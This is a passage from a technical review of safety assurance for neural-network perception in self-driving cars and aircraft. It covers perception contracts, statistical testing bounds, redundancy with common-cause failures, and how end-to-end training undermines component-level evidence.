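With the monitor attached, a program for analysing probabilistic models confirmed that the airplane in the model never breaks a limit. But the probability that the monitor has stopped the airplane approaches 1 as taxiing continues. This was true of both networks, although the probability rose much more slowly for the more accurate one.

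At the published rates, a centred airplane pointing straight gets a wrong "turn right" command about 29% of the time, mostly because the network misjudges the heading. From the resulting position, about 26% of estimates violate the assumption. Including the equivalent errors to the left, the monitor would stop the airplane within two steps in about 8% of runs.

These probabilities describe only the 11,108 images and could differ for other taxiways or weather. The model also draws each estimate independently, but errors on consecutive images tend to occur together, and it takes several errors in the same direction to steer an airplane off a taxiway.

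### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption takes no account of what the network can do, so it may ask for more than the network can deliver. Astorga, Mitra and colleagues proposed the perception contract, which uses information from both sides. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map M that gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of acceptable readings. It has to meet two conditions:

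- **Conformance.** In every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's reading is in M(x).
- **Correctness.** The system stays safe if the reading can be any value in M(x).

If conformance and correctness both hold in every state the system can reach, the system is safe. This is the basic assume-guarantee rule, with "every reading is in M(x)" as the assumption. Enlarging the sets M(x) makes conformance easier and correctness harder, so a useful contract has to be loose enough for the network to meet and tight enough for the safety proof.

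The car shows why the bound should vary with the state. Suppose the distance network's error is at most 5% of the true distance. It can then be wrong by 5 m at 100 m, which breaks the 2 m guarantee. But M(d) can instead be the range from 0.95d to 1.05d. When the lorry is 37.3 m away, the reading is at most 39.2 m, which is below the 39.3 m threshold, so the car has already requested full braking and stops in time. The same proof works for errors of up to about 5.3%. At 6%, the car could start braking at 37.1 m and would hit the lorry at about 1.6 m/s.

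Suppose that low sun raises the error to 12%. A contract that covers all weather must allow a 12% error, and it fails the correctness condition because the car might not brake until 35.1 m and would then hit the lorry at about 5 m/s. The engineers can exclude low sun from the contract and prove safety for the remaining conditions, or they can raise the braking threshold to 41.8 m, which restores the proof but makes the car brake unnecessarily early on other days.

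Li, Yang and colleagues automate the exclusion of conditions with an algorithm that learns a contract from samples and tries to prove the system safe with it. If the proof fails, the algorithm narrows the conditions and tries again, until the proof succeeds or it finds a case where the real system breaks its requirement. The algorithm is guaranteed to finish if the learned contracts become more precise as the conditions narrow, an assumption the researchers support with experiments.

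The algorithm was tested in simulation on an aircraft that lands by camera from 2,300 m out and a drone that flies through a series of gates. For each system, it found conditions in which the proof succeeds. It also found conditions that could make the landing system unsafe, such as a sun low on the horizon. The perception software in both systems was far too complex for neural network solvers, but the method only needs to run the software on samples.

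### What the samples support

To learn the contract, the algorithm picks n states and environments at random and records the network's reading for each. It fits one curve to the typical reading and another to the size of the error, so that a chosen fraction of the samples falls inside the contract. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, then limits how far the true fraction p can lie below the fraction p̂ in the samples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

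p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The carmaker needs about 34,500 samples to be 99.9% confident that the gap is at most one percentage point. If 99.5% of the samples are inside the contract, at least 98.5% of all readings should be too.

The safety proof, however, requires every reading to satisfy the contract, so it does not cover a drive in which one of the remaining 1.5% occurs. Those readings may be concentrated where they do the most harm, for instance just over the crests of hills. Tools such as ScenicProver can combine a contract tested in this way with proved contracts for other components, but the combined result is then probabilistic.

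The inequality also requires the contract to be fixed before anyone draws the samples. The published algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it counts, which makes the fraction look better than it is. Drawing new samples for the count would solve this, but the bound, like any such bound, would still depend on sampling the right roads and weather.

### How often researchers state the assumption

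Researchers should at least tell readers what they assume about perception, whatever their method. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, checked this for cyber-physical systems (physical machines under computer control). They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 and labelled them by subject.

Assumptions about the mathematical model of the system made up 53.8% of the assumption labels, while those about sensing or perception made up only 8.5%. Safety was the most common guarantee, at 27% of the guarantee labels, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance or feasibility guarantees. Assumptions specific to neural networks were also rare, even though the machines often contained a neural network. These assumptions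 mostly described properties that come from training, such as a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input.

Some of these numbers probably understate the care that researchers took. The survey assigned its labels by hand and acknowledges that its broad label for system abstractions may have absorbed assumptions about perception. It also notes that its sample leans towards modelling and verification, and that page limits may have forced researchers to leave out some assumptions. Even so, an engineer who wants to reuse one of these guarantees often can't tell how good the perception has to be.

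The survey recommends stating limits on noise and delay and a minimum detection rate, then showing how the guarantee changes as these are relaxed. The braking calculation did this by giving the impact speed for a network accurate only to 3 m.

*VISION-SLS* (2026), a method for designing a controller around learned perception, states that its safety guarantee holds only if its bound on the perception error is valid. In a comparison on a small autonomous racing car, it was safe in 100% of runs, against 93% for an earlier method. This result shows that the controller uses the bound well, but not that the bound holds for a new track or a different sensor.

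### Finding out that the assumption is false

A perception contract can't serve directly as a monitor, because checking whether a reading is in M(x) requires the true state x. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) instead use the contract to find the true states that could have produced each reading, and make the controller act on the most dangerous one. If the car's contract allows a 5% error, a reading of 42 m means that the lorry is between 40 m and 44.2 m away, so the controller should behave as if it were 40 m away.

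They learn this range of states from data and tested the method in a simulator on cars following another vehicle in rain, fog and clear weather. The original perception software led to unsafe behaviour in 45 scenarios. The correction prevented it in 33 of them and lengthened the corrected journeys by only 2.8% on average. The researchers suggest that the correction failed in the other 12 because the learned range didn't fully match the real perception software. The correction can't detect such a mismatch because it relies on the learned range being correct.

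Engineers can test whether a contract still applies before they use a system somewhere new. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) notes that earlier methods give no guarantee once the images differ from those used to build the model. It replaces each measured error rate with a range and proves a safety probability that holds for all rates within those ranges. Engineers then collect data in the new environment and calculate how probable it is that the new error rates also fall within the ranges. A team taking a car to Norway, for example, could state the probability that the car is safe and how confident it is that this claim holds on Norwegian roads. The paper tests the method on two small simulated problems, one of them a toy car climbing a hill. The method also needs the true states in the new data, so somebody would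 first have to drive the Norwegian roads with a laser scanner.

A car in normal use has no such record of the truth, but it can make partial checks. If it is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry, the measured distance should fall by 2 m every tenth of a second, so a reading that jumps by 10 m must be wrong. If every reading is 5 m too long, however, the distance still falls at the right rate and the check misses the error. If the network never detects the lorry, there are no readings to check.

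A radar can expose the 5 m error if it measures distance more accurately than the camera and doesn't fail in the same conditions. But then the car could use the radar's distance for braking, and the contract on the network's distance would matter much less. The network would still have to decide whether the object ahead is something to brake for, which a radar can't check.

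## Can test results for a learned component support a system failure rate?

Standards for hand-written software avoid failure rates. DO-178C assigns none, and Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that standards prescribe development methods instead because engineers have no widely accepted way to validate software reliability statistically. A learned component's requirement, however, is stated as a rate. For example, the distance estimate may be too long in at most a given fraction of images. Engineers have to work out how errors at that rate affect the whole car, then show by testing that the rate is low enough.

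### Adding up the probabilities

A probabilistic contract adds a number to an ordinary one: the component satisfies the contract with probability at least p. Suppose two components satisfy theirs with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The first fails with probability at most 1 − p₁ and the second with probability at most 1 − p₂. The chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of the two, so both contracts hold with probability at least

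1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1

This is the union bound. It works whether or not the failures are independent.

The car has three contracts, for the distance software, the decision software and the brakes. If each holds in 99.9% of encounters with a stationary obstacle, all three hold in at least 99.7%. If failures were independent, the figure would be 0.999³, or about 99.7%. If all three components always failed in the same encounters, it would be 99.9%. Dependence between failures therefore makes little difference when the system needs every component to work, but it makes a great deal of difference when one component is supposed to cover for another.

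To compare 99.7% with a required rate, engineers have to convert failures per encounter into failures per hour. Werling and colleagues explain how when describing the safety framework for BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. In one of their examples, with illustrative numbers, a vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours of driving. If the car met broken-down lorries that often, a failure in 0.3% of encounters would mean up to 6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, or one every 17,000 hours. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, is 60,000 times lower.

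Their example also runs the calculation backwards, starting from a limit of one death per billion hours from this scenario. They assume that every failure causes a collision and that one collision in ten is fatal. The system may then fail in at most one encounter in two million. Dividing this limit equally among the car's three contracts allows each one failure in six million encounters.

### Trials without a failure

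If a system fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of passing all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 3/n.

Showing that a component fails no more than once in two million encounters takes six million encounters without a failure. With one encounter every 50 hours, that is 300 million hours of driving. Showing a failure rate of no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour takes three billion failure-free hours, or 34 years of continuous flight by 10,000 aircraft. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developers then retrain the network, the count starts again unless they can argue that the earlier evidence still applies.

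Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot feasibly show that life-critical flight software is reliable enough, and Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars in 2016. Human driving in the United States results in roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars nearly 14 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles an hour. Werling and colleagues call the attempt to prove safety through test driving the "Approval Trap".

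Images of the same object also shouldn't be counted as independent trials. If a car films a lorry for four seconds at ten images a second, a network that has never learned this kind of lorry will probably miss it in all 40 images. Suppose the network misses one image in a hundred overall. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing a lorry in ten consecutive images would be 10⁻²⁰. But if one lorry in 10,000 is of a kind the network can't recognise, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁴. Testers should count lorries, or preferably separate drives, instead of images.

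In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how confident an assessor can be when they doubt that trials are independent. In their example, confidence that the error probability is below 1% first grows with the number of failure-free decisions, then shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. A very long run of successes could also mean that the system stayed in easy conditions. For example, a million good estimates from one dry motorway in July may be weak evidence of how well the system will perform in November.

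### Testing only where nothing is known

One reply to these numbers is to test less of the system. ScenicProver, the tool that Vin and colleagues used in the braking study described earlier, lets engineers combine evidence of different kinds. They describe the system as components with defined inputs and outputs, write a contract for each, and describe the surroundings in Scenic, a language for generating random scenes. Each contract then needs one of three kinds of evidence:

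- **Tests.** The tool draws random scenes, simulates them and calculates a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds. The calculation is an exact version of the 3/n rule that also allows for failures.
- **Proofs.** The user supplies a proof that the program Lean 4 can check. A valid proof gives a probability of 1.
- **Assumptions.** The user states a probability and a confidence level, and is responsible for the justification.

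ScenicProver combines the probabilities with the union bound and multiplies the confidence levels, so two results at 99.9% confidence give one at 99.8%. Multiplying them assumes that the evidence is independent, and independent evidence is easier to arrange than independent failures. The tool prints the result as a tree that traces the claim about the whole system back to the tests, proofs and assumptions.

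Most of the saving comes from an operation that Vin and colleagues call the weak merge. It joins a proved contract and a tested contract that cover the same component under different conditions. If a random scene's starting conditions show that the proof applies, the tool counts the scene as a success without simulating it.

In the braking case, a car must stay more than 5 m from the one ahead. It takes the median of three distance readings. The radar's specification promises an error of at most 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's promises the same in weather without rain or snow. The camera comes with no promise. When two readings are within 0.1 m of the truth, so is the median, and this proof covers the scenes where both specifications apply. The appendix gives the results after eight hours of simulation:

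| | Perception tested in all conditions | Perception tested only where the proof doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes counted | 3,594 | 5,519, of which 1,876 needed no simulation |
| Scenes with a distance error above 0.1 m | 220 | 197 |
| Lower bound for the perception contract | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Assumed bound for the brakes | 99% | 99% |
| Lower bound for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

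The last row follows from the union bound, since 92.55 + 99 − 100 = 91.55. According to the appendix, the method in the first column also splits the car into components and uses the same proofs and assumptions for the control system and brakes, although the paper describes it as testing the car as a monolith. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of the sensor specifications.

More testing would help very little. The distance was wrong in about 3.6% of the scenes counted in the second column, so even unlimited simulation would raise the figure for the car only to about 95.4%. The car is probably safer than that, because an error slightly above 0.1 m rarely causes a crash. The proof doesn't account for this, because it covers only the drives in which every component satisfies its contract.

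The second case is a simulated drone that flies along a wall in wind. It must stay at least 1 m from the wall and the floor, and keep approaching them when far away. It estimates its position from satellite navigation and from a camera combined with motion sensors. The proof covers scenes with good satellite reception and limited wind, which make up 53% of the total. ScenicProver could therefore count 3,718 scenes in eight hours, compared with 1,752 when it simulated the whole drone for each scene. Neither set contained a failure. The lower bound on the probability that the drone meets its requirements was 99.81% with the proof and 99.61% without it, both at 99.9% confidence.

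These bounds follow almost directly from the number of scenes. At 99.9% confidence, the 3/n rule becomes 6.9/n, which gives 0.19% for 3,718 scenes. The proof roughly doubled the number of scenes and so roughly halved the bound on the failure probability. This is useful, but a rate of one in two million is nearly 4,000 times lower than 0.19%.

Several contracts in these cases rest on untested assumptions, including the sensor specifications, the behavior of the car's speedometer and brakes, and the drone's response to commands in wind. Vin and colleagues suggest that manufacturers' specifications or wind-tunnel tests could support these assumptions. Neither the drone's nor the car's simulated sensors contain a trained network. The bounds therefore apply to the simulated systems, and the authors leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The 99.81% is a probability per simulated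 flight, so engineers would still have to convert it into a rate per hour.

At the drone's pace, one machine would need about three and a half years to show a failure rate of at most one in two million with 99.9% confidence, and 40 machines would need about a month. Simulation can therefore provide enough trials, but the uncertainty is then about how well the simulator matches reality. If the component recognises a simulated lorry but would miss the real one in even one encounter in 100,000, that difference alone is 20 times the permitted failure probability.

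### Starting from earlier evidence

The 3/n rule does not use anything engineers knew before the test. They can include that knowledge with Bayesian statistics, by starting from a probability distribution over possible failure rates and updating it with the test results. However, the starting distribution is hard to justify. With conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Salako and Muhammad extend, an assessor has to state only a few beliefs. Of all the distributions that fit these beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

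Suppose the assessor needs 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a billion decisions. Before testing, the assessor is 90% sure that it meets a much stricter target t of about one in nine billion. The most sceptical distribution compatible with this puts 90% of the probability exactly at t and the other 10% just above the limit b of one in a billion. After n decisions without a failure, the confidence is

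0.9(1 − t)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − t)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − b)ⁿ]

With the earlier evidence, reaching 95% confidence takes about 840 million decisions instead of three billion. That is less than a fourfold reduction, even for an assessor who was already 90% sure that the system was nine times better than necessary. An assessor who starts 50% sure gets no reduction. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing the initial belief on tests, the rigour of development and experience with comparable systems. Rigour of development is weaker evidence for a network whose weights nobody can trace to requirements than it is for hand-written code.

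Under this method, a single failure can greatly increase the testing needed or make it impossible to regain confidence. Failures are either false alarms or misses. If the assessor can't rule out that a good system never makes one of these errors, the most sceptical distribution is one in which good systems never make it. A single error of that kind then shows that the system isn't good, so confidence drops to zero and no number of later successes restores it. An assessor who can justify a minimum rate for each kind of error can regain confidence, but after about 900 billion successes and one failure, getting back to 95% takes around 10 trillion further successes.

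If the log records that something failed but not how, the same calculation requires only about a thousandth as many successes, so the missing detail makes the system look better. A carmaker's records should distinguish failing to detect a lorry from braking for no reason.

### Choosing the scenes

Testers can also stage dangerous situations instead of sampling at random. Suppose one stationary lorry in 10,000 is just over the crest of a hill. Random testing would need about three million encounters to produce 300 of these, but a team could stage 300 on a test track. If the network detects all 300, its miss rate over crests is at most 1% with 95% confidence, so misses over crests affect at most one encounter in a million.

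This works only if the figure of one in 10,000 is right and somebody thought of crests. The team also has to do the same for every other kind of scene and add the results. The sum leaves out any dangerous kind of scene that nobody listed, however often it occurs on the road.

Werling and colleagues use designed experiments to find which conditions affect each sensor's performance. Engineers list possible influences and then vary them on a test track. In an example with invented data, 100 trials that changed one influence at a time showed no effect from the obstacle's angle, because the angle mattered only at high speed and was varied only at low speed. A design that tested all 16 combinations of four influences found the effect with 96 trials.

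All these estimates depend on where the team collected the data. Peper and colleagues developed a method for this problem. With it, developers might be 70% confident that a system will succeed in at least 58% of runs somewhere new. These figures are close to those for one of their test systems, a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. Four sets of new data from unchanged surroundings gave between 65% and 78% confidence that the old model still applied. Ten sets from strongly altered surroundings gave 0% confidence, and the agent's success rate there had fallen to between 2.5% and 50%.

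The method recognised large changes, but the comparison left out smaller ones because their true status was unclear. The confidence is a median over the squares of a grid, so it can be much lower in up to half of them. The guarantee of 58% was very cautious, given that all 1,000 runs in unchanged surroundings succeeded. Dividing the space into smaller squares can tighten such a guarantee but makes the model larger, and the model for the waypoint agent, which has only two coordinates, already had about 16,000 transitions. Even without these limits, the method estimates success rates that are far from those that safety requirements demand.

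### Two detectors that miss the same lorry

Redundancy looks like the best way to support a very low system failure rate with component tests, because a redundant system can fail far less often than its individual components. In an example from Werling and colleagues, three sensors watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If their misses are independent, the estimated probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data.

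The same arithmetic works for the target of one failure in two million. Three independent channels with equal miss rates meet it if each misses about one obstacle in 2,450. A team could show that miss rate for one channel with about 7,300 encounters and no misses.

How often two detectors both miss the same object depends on whether their misses are independent. If each detector misses one lorry in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same lorry once in 100 million encounters. If 1% of each detector's misses come from a cause that makes both miss, that cause alone produces a joint miss once in a million encounters, which is 100 times as often. Reliability engineers call the share of failures that come from a common cause the beta factor.

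| Misses with a shared cause | How often both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | About 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| All | 1 in 10,000 |

The shared cause also limits what better detectors can achieve. Halving each detector's miss rate cuts the rate of independent double misses to a quarter, but only halves the rate of double misses with a shared cause. In the design with three voting channels, a cause that defeats all three in 1% of misses would raise the failure probability to about nine times the target.

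The detectors can miss the same lorry more often than their overall miss rates imply, even without a common flaw. Suppose that low sun affects one lorry in 1,000, and that each detector misses 10% of those lorries and no others. Each then misses one lorry in 10,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent among the sunlit lorries, both detectors miss 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all lorries, or one in 100,000. That is 1,000 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates, because low sun makes both detectors more likely to miss.

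Using different kinds of sensor helps, but they can still share weaknesses. Werling and colleagues say that radar and lidar (a laser scanner) can both struggle to separate stationary objects from the background, so both may miss one. This is the car's situation with the lorry. Their framework therefore measures each channel separately for each hazardous scenario, then models the remaining shared influences with a Bayesian network, a graph of which quantities affect which. An influence too weak to matter for any single sensor still belongs in the graph if it affects several. In their example, the developers also train the radar, lidar and camera networks on separate datasets.

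### What this does to ASIL decomposition

A carmaker might want to replace one ASIL D distance network with two at ASIL B, one for each of two cameras. The dependent failure analysis that this requires would catch a shared chip or software routine. But two networks trained on similar data can both depend on the warning triangle behind a broken-down lorry, even if they run on separate chips and share no code. The common cause is then that the training data lack pictures of lorries without triangles, and an analyst would not find this in the circuit diagram or the code. A faulty labelling guideline, or a pretrained network that both teams started from, could also be a common cause.

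Decomposition also requires each part to satisfy the original safety requirement on its own, which Werling and colleagues consider impossible for perception channels. A network that sometimes misses an obstacle fails this condition, however independent the two channels are. In their framework, each channel therefore keeps the original integrity level. A lower level would also have no clear meaning for a network, since they note that ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't vary its development methods by integrity level. Carmakers can still use redundancy to reduce the system's failure rate, but they have to support the claimed reduction with measurements.

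In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a hand-written program that different people had written separately from the same specification. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Networks trained on overlapping data have at least as much in common, and even the runway sign study does not report how often its two networks were wrong together.

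Showing that two networks rarely miss together takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of one network's misses also defeat the other, a team needs about 300 misses by the first network, with the second network right every time. If the first network misses once in 10,000 encounters, that takes three million encounters. The team would need the same number to show directly that both networks miss together at most once in a million encounters. Butler and Finelli had already argued that tests can't establish the independence of redundant software at very low failure rates. A team can collect misses faster by choosing difficult scenes, but the result then applies only to the kinds of difficulty it chose.

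## What is lost when the components are trained together or merged into one network?

The contracts, the braking proof and most of the tests refer to the reading in metres that the distance software passes to the decision software. Developers of self-driving cars increasingly train these two components together, which can change what the reading means or remove it.

### Three designs

The most conservative design keeps the learned modules separate and trains each on its own task. The distance network learns from images with measured distances, and a decision network learns from scenes whose distances are known. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, works roughly this way. Its *Compound AI* (2025) divides driving into sensing, planning and acting, each with its own model or models, although the company also uses some end-to-end learning. With separate training, the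 2 m guarantee still applies to a quantity that engineers defined, and engineers can trace each requirement to a module's data and tests, though not to its weights.

Developers can also keep the modules but train them jointly on the final output. The training algorithm then passes corrections backwards from the driving decision into perception. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how the robotaxi company Waymo does this. One module fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. The modules exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers that get their meaning from training. The model also outputs objects and a road layout in a form that engineers and other software can read. A contract can apply to those outputs but not to the embeddings.

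In the most merged design, one network goes from sensor data to a trajectory or to the controls. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says that in its system the gradients (the correction signals) "flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs", according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. The London company Wayve also aims to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions, as Shirouzu reported for Reuters. In such a design, only the contract for the whole car remains: given a clear view, enough grip and a permitted speed, the car stops before the lorry.

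| | Modules trained separately | Modules trained jointly | One network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes between stages | Quantities that engineers defined | Learned embeddings, sometimes with readable outputs alongside | Nothing that engineers defined |
| Contracts that can still apply | Each module and the whole car | The readable outputs and the whole car | The whole car |
| Where a requirement's trace leads | Data and tests for each module | Data and tests for the readable outputs, and tests of the car | Data and tests for the car |

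Real products don't fit neatly into these columns. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". In the same article, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo notes that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, not how many modules it has.

A maker of a single network can still write a structured safety case, but has to divide it differently. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author from Wayve, divides the argument by phase of work: requirements, verification and validation, and the period after release. Within each phase it considers people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. An auditor can trace a claim to its evidence, but that evidence consists of activities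 and test results for the whole car. The argument contains no claim about how accurately the car judges distance unless the developers add an output that lets them measure this.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose the carmaker keeps the distance and decision networks but trains them together on when the car should brake. The distance network ends up reporting 0.8 of the true distance, and the decision network learns to brake at a reading of 31.5 m. The lorry is then 31.5 / 0.8, or about 39.4 m, away, so the car stops with about 2 m to spare. The car passes every braking test even though the reading is nearly 8 m too short when braking starts, about four times the error that the perception contract allows.

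Training has no reason to correct this. If the distance network reports s times the true distance and the decision network brakes at a reading of T, the car brakes at a true distance of T/s. A training score based on braking depends only on that ratio, so s = 0.8 with T = 31.5 scores the same as s = 1 with T = 39.4. More generally, let p be the perception module, π the decision module and h any reversible change to what passes between them. Then

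(π ∘ h⁻¹) ∘ (h ∘ p) = π ∘ p

The two sides describe cars that behave identically but have different parts. When thousands of numbers pass between the modules instead of one, h can be chosen in many more ways.

Now the team replaces the distance network with an accurate one that satisfies the 2 m contract and does better on every perception test. The decision network still brakes when the reading is 31.5 m, which is now the true distance. The car covers 4 m before the brakes engage and has 27.5 m left, so it hits the lorry at about 8 m/s, or 30 km/h. If the new network overestimates the distance by 2 m, which the contract permits, the impact speed is nearly 10 m/s.

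Different conditions can do similar damage without any change to the software. If the original network's estimate is 0.9 of the true distance under an overcast sky, it is more accurate than usual, but the car brakes at 35 m and hits the lorry at about 5 m/s.

In the braking proof, correct parts implied a correct car. A correct car never guaranteed correct parts, because two bugs in hand-written code can also cancel out. But engineers tested each hand-written part against its own requirement, so they would have found the factor of 0.8. Joint training favours any combination of parts that drives well, and a team that tests only the driving does not learn whether each part is correct.

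The team could write new contracts to match what training produced. For the car to stop, the reading must have fallen to 31.5 m by the time the lorry is 37.3 m away, so a contract that the network never reports more than 84% of the true distance is enough to make the proof work again. But the team can find this limit only after training, and the next training run may need a different one. If the modules exchange thousands of unlabelled numbers, nobody knows what the contract should mention.

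Separate training alone doesn't prevent the problem. If the team trains the distance network first and then trains the decision network on its readings, the decision network will still learn to brake at 31.5 m. To avoid this, the team has to train the decision network on true distances with added errors of up to 2 m, so that it works with any distance network that satisfies the contract.

### Swapping one module

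Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, measured the effect of such a swap in the driving simulator CARLA. Their perception network uses cameras and lidar to draw a map of the scene from above. A driving policy chooses the car's actions using the internal numbers from which the network draws the map. The researchers then trained a second perception network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights.

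The second network drew maps about as well as the first, with an overlap score of 0.586 against 0.593. But connecting it to the existing policy lowered the driving score from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100, and the car completed only about 54% of its route. Connecting a network trained for a different camera arrangement lowered the score to 15.31.

The two networks' maps are interchangeable, but the policy uses the networks' internal numbers, which encode the scene differently in each network. In this experiment, training the policy on an interface that no engineer had defined was enough to cause the problem, even without joint training of perception and driving.

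Retraining the policy brought the score back to 99.12. An alternative called "stitching", which adds a small layer to translate the new network's output into the form the old policy was trained on, scored 98.51. In the formula above, this layer approximates the h that relates the two networks. For the new camera arrangement, stitching took 0.91 hours and retraining took 22.18, but the car drove less well with stitching, scoring 91.19 against 97.56. All these scores come from one simulated scenario, a right turn into dense traffic.

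Stitching restores driving performance, but it doesn't let the team reuse its evidence about the policy. A car that scores 98.5 instead of 98.6 could fail in different places than the original car, and the average score wouldn't show it. To reuse the evidence, the team would need a bound, over all images, on how far the translated numbers can stray from the old ones. Proving that bound is as hard as proving the 2 m guarantee.

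### What retraining does to the evidence

With separate modules and a contract between them, the carmaker could retrain the distance network, test it again and leave the rest of the assurance argument unchanged. Joint retraining can change every weight in the system, even if the team only wanted it to recognise a new kind of traffic cone. The evidence about lorries then comes from an earlier version of the system, and any count of failure-free encounters restarts from zero.

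The tests also become harder to run. The true distance in a recorded image doesn't depend on what the car does next, so a team can check a new distance network overnight on old recordings. A network that controls the brakes changes what its camera sees a moment later. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replaying recorded data to stepping into a video, because the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car. Waymo therefore relies on closed-loop simulation, in which other road users do react. Each new version of a merged network needs such tests and an argument that the simulator is realistic enough.

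Testers also lose a way to test the planner on its own. *EMPERROR* (2024) is a model that imitates a perception system's mistakes. Testers can use it to give a planner realistic but wrong lists of object boxes and look for collisions. This works only if the planner takes such lists as input, and *EMPERROR* leaves an extension to learned features for future work.

### Assurance levels, incidents and suppliers

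In a car with separate modules, the software that brakes for obstacles might need ASIL D, while the software that smooths the ride needs a much lower level. A single network has no set of weights that only handles braking, so the strictest level required by any of its functions applies to the whole network. The carmaker can't use ASIL decomposition inside the network, because decomposition requires independent parts. In aviation, adding a second network and a monitor to the runway sign classifier justified Level D for each network. If a merged network performs the whole function, any such additions must be outside it.

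Finding the cause of an accident also becomes harder. If the car with separate modules hits a lorry, an investigator can look up the reading logged when the lorry was 37.3 m away. A reading above 39.3 m means the distance software broke its contract. If the reading was lower and nothing had requested braking, the decision software was at fault. If both worked correctly, the investigator checks the brakes and the road.

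The same log is misleading for the pair with cancelling errors. After the swap, it records an accurate distance network and a decision network that braked at 31.5 m, just as it had on thousands of safe drives. Neither network behaved unusually, and the investigator could not find the mismatch without knowing how the team trained them.

With a single network, the log contains images and commands. Engineers can rerun the network on altered images, for instance without the warning triangle behind the lorry, and see whether it brakes differently. This can reveal a cause, but only if somebody thinks of the right alteration. Engineers then repair the network by adding data and retraining it, so they have to review the existing evidence again. Understanding AI reports that even Elluswamy, who argues for merged networks, said Tesla used to prefer modules because they were "so much easier to debug".

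Joint training can also invalidate a supplier's evidence. If a supplier delivers camera and distance software with test results for the 2 m guarantee, and the carmaker trains that network further together with its own, the results no longer apply to the network in the car. Freezing the supplier's weights keeps the results valid, but the decision network may still learn to compensate for that product's particular errors, and the carmaker then can't change supplier without retraining. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists being able to improve modules independently as an advantage of modular designs, as long as the outputs between them stay functional.

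### Adding readable outputs

One remedy is for a jointly trained network to report objects and distances alongside its driving decision. Waymo's readable outputs are an example. Understanding AI explains that engineers who know what is in a scene can check whether the sensor module found all of it. The carmaker could similarly check a reported distance against a laser scanner's measurement, and trace a perception requirement to that output.

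The braking proof requires the decision to depend on the reported distance. If the decision uses the embeddings instead, the network can correctly report 39.4 m while basing the decision on a value equivalent to 31.5 m. Tests of the reported distance then give little evidence of when the car will brake. The developers could restore the contract by forcing the decision to use only the reported distance, but this would discard the extra information that the embeddings were meant to carry.

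Better perception scores do not always mean better driving. According to *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), high-resolution internal representations have improved perception scores, but compressing the representation before it reaches the planner made driving substantially more robust in closed-loop tests.

Readable outputs are more useful when a separate check can use them to reject a path that runs through a reported lorry. Waymo considers such a validation layer non-negotiable and describes it as independent, but also says the main model produces signals for validating trajectories. To the extent that the check relies on those signals, a lorry that the sensor module misses can be absent from both the plan and the information used to check it.

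*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes that large learned models should not control a vehicle directly. Instead, they would fill in an explicit description of the scene, with defined units, a measure of uncertainty and a way to report "unknown". Developers would write assumptions and expected properties for this interface and keep a version of them for each version of the model and its training data. The proposal is a research agenda without a finished system, and the paper acknowledges that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions would still introduce errors into the description. The interface would, however, restore a point in the system where the 2 m guarantee could apply.

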